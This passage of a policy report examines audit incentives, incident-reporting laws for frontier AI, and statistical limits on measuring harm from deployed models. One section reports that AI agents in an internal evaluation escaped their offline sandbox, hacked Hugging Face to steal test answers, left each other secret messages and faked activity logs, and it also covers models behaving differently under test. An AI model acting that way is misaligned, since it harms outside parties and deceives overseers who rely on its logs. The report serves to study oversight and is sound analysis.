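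The Temu case will test whether enforcement can improve the studies. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that under a plan the Commission accepted in October, Temu must carry out a risk analysis specific to its marketplace and use "reliable metrics" to find out whether its measures reduce the risk. It must also examine whether its recommender system spreads illegal products. Euronews' *EU warns Temu over failing to stop sale of illegal and unsafe* (2026) reports that in November, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had also broken the rules on illegal and unsafe products. Temu's interim assessment under the plan is due around the end of February 2027.

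## Who picks the evaluator and what a bad result costs

The Commission could fine Temu because the Digital Services Act makes a careless risk assessment an offence in itself. Under many other laws, a company faces little or no penalty for an assessment too superficial to find problems, and a thorough assessment may produce evidence against it.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes a costly review that the brewer Coors carried out of its own plant in Colorado. Coors discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions and told the state, which would never have noticed the problem by itself. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines.

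Forcing companies to publish what they know can therefore discourage them from learning more. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that mandatory disclosure is better for any given amount of knowledge, because consumers can use the information. But firms gather more information if they can keep bad results private, so voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. A law can require the study as well as its publication, as New York's does, but the company usually still influences how thorough the study is.

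### When it pays to report

In Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, the basic idea is that a firm reports its own violation if

penalty for reporting < chance of being caught × penalty if caught

Suppose a factory that dumps waste faces a $1 million fine, and inspectors catch one dumper in five. Staying silent costs $200,000 on average. If the fine for those who confess is $190,000, the factory will report its dumping. A $300,000 fine for confessing would produce no reports, even though it is less than a third of the full fine.

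The lower fine hardly weakens deterrence, because dumping still costs the factory about as much as before. The regulator doesn't have to spend money detecting violations that firms report, and the factory pays a certain fine instead of risking a larger one.

The same comparison helps explain why some New York employers post no audit. If an employer that posts nothing has a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of paying the maximum fine of $547,500 a year, its expected cost is about $11,000. If publishing a low impact ratio makes the employer 3 percentage points more likely to lose a $1 million discrimination case, the expected cost of publishing is $30,000. Publishing would be cheaper only if the city imposed the maximum fine on more than about one in 18 of the employers that post no audit.

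### When the company has to look first

Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that the firms in Kaplow and Shavell's model already know what they have done wrong. A company with a flawed algorithm often doesn't know about the flaw and has to pay for an investigation to find it. The investigation also creates documents that make it easier for a regulator to discover the problem.

Suppose a fault in a company's software does $1 million of harm to other people. Finding the fault would cost $50,000, and fixing it another $400,000. If the company doesn't fix it, the regulator has a 50 percent chance of discovering it if the company has investigated and a 20 percent chance if it hasn't. The regulator sets the fine at $2 million, so that a company that ignores a fault it knows about expects to pay $1 million, the same as the harm.

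| Invented example | Doesn't look | Looks and fixes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the company | $400,000 (20% of the fine) | $450,000 |
| Cost to society | $1,000,000 | $450,000 |

The company saves $50,000 by not looking, although looking would have saved society $550,000.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is a higher fine for companies that didn't investigate. If that fine were $5 million, a company that never investigated would expect to pay $1 million, so investigating would be much cheaper. But a regulator can rarely observe how hard a company investigated. It can use indirect signs, such as whether the company itself disclosed the violation and corrected it.

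Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived the part of a fine that reflects a violation's seriousness if a company finds the violation through systematic audits, discloses it within 10 days and corrects it within 60. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that companies mostly disclosed violations that were minor compared with those EPA inspections uncovered. This may be partly because the policy excludes violations that may cause serious harm.

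*Operational Agency* (2026) notes that US product liability law can treat sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so ignorance isn't always a defence. This makes it riskier for sellers to skip testing, but a victim still has to show what the missing test would have found.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, based on experience in nuclear energy, aviation and cybersecurity, that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible AI developers. This may be true for companies that expect good results, but the argument is less likely to persuade those that expect bad ones, such as the New York employers that paid for audits and then withheld them.

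### Laws that make bad news safer

Some laws make a bad result less damaging by limiting how others can use it. In 1996 Congress gave US lenders a privilege for self-tests, which the Federal Reserve Board (1997) put into regulations. For example, a lender might send pairs of fictitious applicants, alike except for race, to its own branches. If the branches treat them differently, neither the government nor a rejected applicant can normally use the results in a case under the federal credit discrimination law.

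CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15*, the official commentary on the rule, sets conditions for keeping a lender's test results privileged. The lender must design the test to check whether it is obeying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the test shows a probable violation, the lender must correct it, which can mean offering loans to people it wrongly refused and compensating them. The lender loses the privilege if it discloses the results. Courts can also order the lender to produce the results when setting a penalty, once someone has proved a violation or the lender has admitted one.

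Two other conditions make the privilege nearly useless for the studies this report covers. The test has to be voluntary, so nothing a government requires can qualify. It also has to produce new information, and a statistical analysis of existing loan files doesn't count. Checking how an algorithm treated last year's real applicants is probably the most informative test a lender could run, but the results wouldn't be protected. Sending the algorithm fictitious applications might qualify. When the rules came out, the trade site BankersOnline complained that the protection was limited and very hard to qualify for.

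Aviation protects individuals who report mistakes. Pilots, mechanics and others can describe a safety problem to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system so that reports don't go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which punishes violations. NASA removes the names, returns the identifying part of the form to the sender, and publishes what it learns. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA has never breached confidentiality.

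If the FAA hears about the same violation from someone else, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of when they should have known about it.

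In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, a pilot loses almost nothing by reporting and risks a penalty by staying silent. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude often knows it soon afterwards. But a company may need a large study to learn that its software works badly for one group, and immunity for reporting doesn't give it a reason to pay for that study.

In a third arrangement, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes, and the U.S. Code bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages over those accidents. The people involved therefore have less reason to fight over the report's conclusions.

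Courts disagree about how much of an NTSB report is barred from evidence. CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* explains that the Board's opinions on probable cause are inadmissible and that at most the factual parts can be used. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a court in Washington State excluded a report even though one side argued that factual information was admissible.

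### What victims lose

Each of these protections can keep useful evidence from someone who was harmed. *Certificates of confidentiality*, an article on a similar privilege for research data, notes that privileges can block subpoenas and warrants as well as the use of evidence at trial. Ireland has exempted clinical audits, in which hospitals check their own care, from its rules on telling patients what went wrong. *Promoting quality improvement* says the exemption should encourage staff to take part without fear of reprisal, but that it also raises considerable concerns about accountability.

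Supporters of protection usually reply that the study would not exist without it, so the victim loses nothing. The original evidence also stays available. A rejected borrower can still demand the loan file, and a crash victim's family can hire its own engineer.

That reply is stronger for air crashes than for algorithms. After a crash, the family knows that something went wrong, but a borrower whom an algorithm wrongly refused may have no reason to suspect it, and one loan file won't reveal a pattern that appears only across thousands. The lender's privilege only partly solves this. A lender has to compensate a specific applicant whom its test identifies, but if the test uses fictitious applicants, the lender doesn't have to search its files for real people treated the same way.

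The argument for privilege also fails when the study would have happened anyway. If a law already requires a bias audit and is enforced, keeping the results secret denies victims evidence without producing any more studies. Privilege makes more sense for voluntary tests, and only if the company has to fix the problems it finds.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding AI developers that join a private oversight scheme from some lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. In those cases, victims would lose their claim against the developer, rather than just one piece of evidence for it. The paper also suggests milder versions, such as a shield that covers only incidents with less than $500 million in property damage.

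### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A company that worries about bad results also benefits from choosing its evaluator. Large platforms in the EU and employers in New York pick and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from factories in India.

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to send the regulator a yearly audit by a private firm they hire themselves. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors were apparently skipping measurements and making up the results.

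Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within two weeks.
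4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
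| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that the colleges put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the drop.

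About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The drop was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Almost all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Limiting the influence of the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimate, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

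The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest audit. In over 70 percent of cases where the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests it helped. The reform also didn't improve coverage, since around three in ten plants filed no audit under either system.

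### From smoke to algorithms

Gujarat's checks worked because there was a right answer to check against. The legal limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the colleges could repeat the reading at the same chimney with the same equipment.

New York's impact ratio is nearly as easy to check. A second auditor could repeat the calculation with the employer's records, which would expose an audit based on random numbers. For credit scores, an evaluator could compare the predictions with later repayments. But two honest auditors of a social media platform could reach different conclusions about the risk to elections, because nobody has settled how to measure it. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might both adopt the same poor method.

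The penalties matter too. Gujarat's regulator could shut down a plant, whereas New York's law requires no action after a low impact ratio. Honest auditors would make New York's published ratios more reliable but might not lead to changes in the tools.

Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a pool are the easiest parts to copy because they don't depend on the method of measurement. They would remove an auditor's reason to please the client, even where nobody can check the auditor's findings. It is unknown how much that would achieve without the repeated readings.

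### How AI auditors are chosen, paid and accredited

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading an AI auditor's independence instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. A company that reviews itself gets 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. An outside firm that the company pays gets 2, the grade they give most third-party audits of algorithms today. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it has an enforceable right of access.

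They also grade the evidence and the auditor's technology, and the lowest of the three grades counts. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get only a 1 if it relied on logs the company could alter.

The grade for technology matters because auditors have started using AI to check AI. Suppose an AI system and an AI auditor each miss 20 percent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 4 percent of faults get past both. If they are built on the same model and miss the same faults, 20 percent get past both, and adding more copies of the auditor won't lower that share. Ghanem and Al-Bander's estimates for whole audits rest on assumed values, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it.

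*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit for companies that develop frontier models. It considers the fourth infeasible today. The first three have increasingly strict rules on independence:

| Level | Main rules on independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditor discloses conflicts of interest | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Auditor is accredited, has varied sources of income and observes cooling-off periods | $1 million or more |
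| 3 | Someone other than the company pays; an oversight body can inspect the audit | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It calls level 3 at least "very difficult today", mainly because auditors would need continuous access to a company's models and decisions. But paying auditors independently doesn't require that access, so a regulator could introduce it at level 1.

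Even an auditor who is paid independently needs enough access to find faults. The consultants who found the errors in the PATTERN score worked for the department responsible for it, but they had the score's code.

Assigning auditors at random would also be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do the same standard measurements. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and each would need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last longer than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client.

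## What the law asks of frontier model developers after release

Laws on frontier models mostly leave developers to assess their own models. After release, developers mainly have to report serious incidents to a government office and describe how they manage risks. The table shows the requirements in force in December 2026 and those of New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Rules | What the company reports | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
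|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | No incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could die or be badly hurt | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an authority such as the police | Anonymous yearly summary for lawmakers, from 2027 |
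| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A new state office | No incident reports |
| EU Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT's search function | Systemic risks | Yearly | European Commission | Risk assessment and audit, after a delay |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

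Article 55 of the Act also makes these developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also promise to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback and giving some independent evaluators free access. But the code doesn't require them to publish how often a model causes harm.

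These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order changes and impose fines (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Regulators can evaluate a model themselves, which could produce measurements that don't depend on the company's own account. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

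The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No evaluation or fine under these rules seems to be public yet.

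The EU has postponed parts of the AI Act, but not its rules for general-purpose models. Rules for some high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products start in August 2028. In practice, this also delays the Act's requirement that providers collect data on how their high-risk systems perform in use, which could produce better evidence.

### California's SB 53

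The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control.
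- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

By law, the reporting form must cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The form doesn't have to cover the model's version or how many people were using it.

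Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of its risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models.

A large developer that breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

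The advocacy group ARI objected that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. ARI predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law defines a critical safety incident the same way but gives companies only 72 hours to report one. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) adds that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as they are in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

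New York also requires large developers to register with the state, so regulators will know which companies say the law applies to them. They don't have that information under New York City's hiring law. However, neither New York's nor California's law requires a company to report on a powerful model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

New York is still building the office that will receive the reports. The office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

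### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated and had until the end of November to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI now has the same duties as the large platforms, including risk assessments and data access for researchers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU but is only part of what people use ChatGPT for. A risk assessment could therefore examine whether ChatGPT misleads voters who search for election news but omit how it responds to people who discuss suicidal thoughts without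 using search.

The researchers' access to data may prove the most useful part, since none of the incident reporting laws gives outsiders a comparable right. The public may not see the risk assessment until early 2028 if publication takes as long as it did in the platforms' first round.

### What the required reports have revealed

The public has learned almost nothing from these duties so far. No incident report under SB 53 or the AI Act seems to be public, and no official count seems to be either. California's first yearly summary is not due until 2027, and New York's law has not taken effect yet.

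The best test of the reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running the agents through an internal cybersecurity evaluation in an environment without internet access. They exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the evaluation's answers.

This happened during development, so it isn't evidence about a product in use, but people might expect an incident reporting law to cover an event this serious. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through California's four categories and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Three of the categories require kinds of harm that hadn't occurred. The fourth, for deceptive models, doesn't require actual harm, but they doubted that the attack met all of its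 conditions, especially the requirement of increased catastrophic risk.

A California official reached the same conclusion at a hearing on August 10, saying the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings strengthen the case that the models deceived their developer, but don't settle whether they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

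At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53. Even if every company is, the first yearly summary could show no incidents for a year in which AI agents attacked several outside organisations, so readers could learn little from a count of zero. If the summary does list incidents, readers won't learn which company or model was involved, because the law requires anonymity.

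The EU's code has a lower reporting threshold because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches that hurt nobody. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. It is unclear whether the code's reporting duty covered an internal test like this one, or whether OpenAI filed a report.

### What came out by other routes

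Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, and disclosed it on July 16. KQED reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI published its own account on July 21.

OpenAI also let METR and Redwood investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local. These findings go far beyond what SB 53's form would have required. They also give a rough participation rate, since more than half of the agents that found the board joined the attack.

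The investigation covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded. Voluntary disclosure therefore produced detailed evidence about the agents but much less about the company.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days after OpenAI did, and none of the incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, from May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it, so the public can't assume that companies voluntarily reveal every incident.

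Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed in August that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattack capability and that the company had paused some internal work on it.

Investigators can compel companies to provide information they don't volunteer. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

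The FTC is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need to show that an incident met SB 53's definition. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Neither the FTC nor the attorney general seems to have published findings yet.

### Harm spread across many users

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these laws requires a company to measure how often a released model harms people.

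Suppose people ask a chatbot 500 million health questions a year, it gives dangerous advice in one answer in 100,000, and one in ten people who get that advice come to serious harm. Each year, it would give 5,000 dangerous answers and 500 people would be seriously harmed. The three state laws would not require the company to report any of these cases, because each is a separate incident and the model neither escaped control nor deceived its developer.

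In the EU, each of the 500 cases could be a serious incident, but, as with medical devices, the reports alone wouldn't show the rate of harm.

The other documents don't fill this gap. A framework describes what a company plans to do, and SB 53's transparency report comes out when a model is released, before most people have used it. The summaries for California's emergency office cover the company's internal use of its models. Arnold and Llerena also warn that tying reporting to a company's risk assessments, without a legal minimum standard for them, gives the company a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

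### Why lawmakers chose incidents and frameworks

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group the governor convened. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in ineffective methods, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to generate that evidence. It lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the technical expertise, and requires them to disclose how they manage risks.

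The legislature also argued in the law itself that quick reports would help the authorities respond to new dangers and that a narrow law would spare smaller companies the burden. Lawmakers kept the reports confidential because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. They also wrote that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor AI's impacts after release, but this is true only of impacts that meet the law's definition.

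Lobbying is another possible explanation. In 2024 the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI had opposed it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying also weakened SB 53. A California Assembly analysis from July 2025 called SB 53 "light-touch" and narrower than its predecessor. Both explanations may be right, since companies that want fewer duties also benefit from an argument for flexibility.

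The worry about locking in bad methods is a good reason not to prescribe one fixed test for every model, but a weaker reason not to require basic figures. A law could require a company to report how many people use a model and what the company's own monitoring finds, and let the company choose its methods.

California may soon go further. It recently passed laws creating a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and a state register of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations from November for wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, and mandatory independent testing that continues after release. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. The announcement doesn't mention measuring how often released models cause harm.

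## Why a general-purpose model in use is hard to measure

Even if a law did require developers to measure how often their released models cause harm, this would be harder than validating a hiring or prison score. PATTERN puts a prisoner in one of four risk levels, and three years later the records show whether police arrested that person again. A chatbot may explain a rash and then draft a will for the same person, and each task has its own kinds of mistakes.

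The developer's records also usually end with the model's answer. If someone asks whether chest pain needs a doctor, the developer can judge the advice but doesn't know whether the person followed it. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people often ignored a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned, so the developer can't tell from the advice alone how things turned out for the person.

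Models also change quickly, sometimes under the same name. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5 released less than three months apart. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, the older version responded as OpenAI wanted 27 percent of the time and the newer one 92 percent. A report of harm that mentioned only "GPT-5" could be about either version.

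Many people use these models through other companies' products. Suppose a pharmacy's app adds its own instructions and drug database to a model, then tells a customer to take the wrong dose. The pharmacy receives the complaint but can't inspect the model, and the developer, which may have a log of the exchange, may never hear about the complaint. An investigator would need information from both companies to find the cause, and outsiders usually have neither company's logs.

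### How many harmless conversations are enough

Serious harm probably happens in a tiny share of conversations, so a study has to examine a great many. Suppose the true share is *p*. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

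upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an evaluator finds no harm in 3,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. To show that no more than one health answer in 100,000 contains dangerous advice, doctors would have to check 300,000 answers and find none that do. At five minutes per answer, that would take one doctor more than 12 years of full-time work.

The rule assumes that the conversations are independent and drawn at random from real use. Suppose the 3,000 conversations came from only 100 people, and a fault affects everyone who writes in a particular language. The evaluator has then checked closer to 100 cases, and the upper limit is about 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

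### Correcting a count from an imperfect detector

Developers can search far more conversations with an automatic detector, which is often another AI model. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of ordinary conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flags include both real cases and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

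Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 80 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity flags 0.15 percent of conversations. The true rate is (0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.06 percent. In a million conversations, the detector would flag 1,500, of which about 500 would be real cases and about 1,000 would be false alarms. It would miss about 125 real cases.

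The result depends heavily on the detector's specificity. In this table, the detector always flags 0.15 percent of conversations and catches 80 percent of real cases.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate | False alarms among the flags |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.18% | 7% |
| 99.95% | 0.13% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 67% |
| 99.85% | 0 | 100% |

If a developer doesn't know whether the specificity of its flagging is 99.85 or 99.95 percent, it can't tell from the number of flags whether the problem exists.

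Reading a sample of the flagged conversations would show how many are false alarms, but not how many real cases the detector missed. In the example, about one in 8,000 unflagged conversations is a missed case. A reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably find none, and by the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the million could still include about 3,000 missed cases.

Counting users instead of conversations makes false alarms more common. If a detector wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 10,000, someone who has 20 conversations a week has a 0.2 percent chance of at least one false flag that week.

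### What OpenAI measured in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last column gives an estimate, based on real use, of how much less often the updated model's responses fell short of OpenAI's standards.

| Sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Fewer poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
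| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

Among 100 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 150,000 people. The percentages for users are several times those for messages, so a reader has to know whether a developer counted users or messages. The two figures in the row on suicide also use different definitions. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

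These figures count people who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Some may have been in crisis before they opened the app, and some may have received useful help. OpenAI reported how its models responded but not what happened to the users.

OpenAI acknowledged that such rare conversations are hard to detect. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it didn't publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't correct for the detector's errors or tell whether OpenAI already did.

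The estimated improvements have a similar gap because OpenAI gave neither the starting rate of poor responses nor the final one. A 65 percent drop could mean that the rate fell from 20 percent to 7, or from 1 percent to 0.35.

It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare more than 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 and earlier models. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. Any two experts agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. This disagreement makes a detector's errors hard to measure, because the calculation assumes that someone knows the right answer.

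The hard test conversations can't provide the missing rates either. OpenAI explains in an addendum to its GPT-5 safety report that it built its new tests around cases its models handled badly, so the error rates on those tests don't represent average use.

An outside researcher could write similar conversations and check how ChatGPT responds, but would need OpenAI's logs to confirm how many real users are in distress or whether responses to them improved. Even OpenAI may have trouble following the trend, since it warned that changes in its methods could make future figures hard to compare with these.

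### Usage studies at Anthropic and newer work at OpenAI

Anthropic has used Clio, a system designed to protect users' privacy, to study how people use its Claude models. A model summarises conversations without personal details and groups similar ones together. Clio then drops groups that are too small, so that staff see general patterns rather than any individual's chats. This works well for finding common uses of Claude but less well for counting rare harms, because the dropped groups may be the ones needed for a safety study. Outsiders also can't rerun the analysis, since they don't have the conversations.

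In a newer OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) used evidence from real use to check the company's own safety tests. They compared how often AI agents doing long tasks responded well to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in tests and in comparable situations in real use.

All six models did worse in the tests than in production. A regulator that saw only the test results would have thought these agents less safe than they were, at least in the situations studied.

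Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct purpose of the test and telling it a false one both changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Some of the poor test results may therefore have come from models misunderstanding what the test was for.

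Outsiders can't make this kind of comparison because only the developer can see both sides of it. Readers also have to trust OpenAI's judgement about which real situations are comparable to the tests. OpenAI is starting to track the gap regularly, and its tracking would be more useful to others if it published the results for each model.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also covers monitoring internal deployment and simulating deployment. Both could help find problems early. But a company's staff differ from the public in what they ask and how well they understand AI, and a simulation can only include the situations its designers think of.

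### When a model suspects a test

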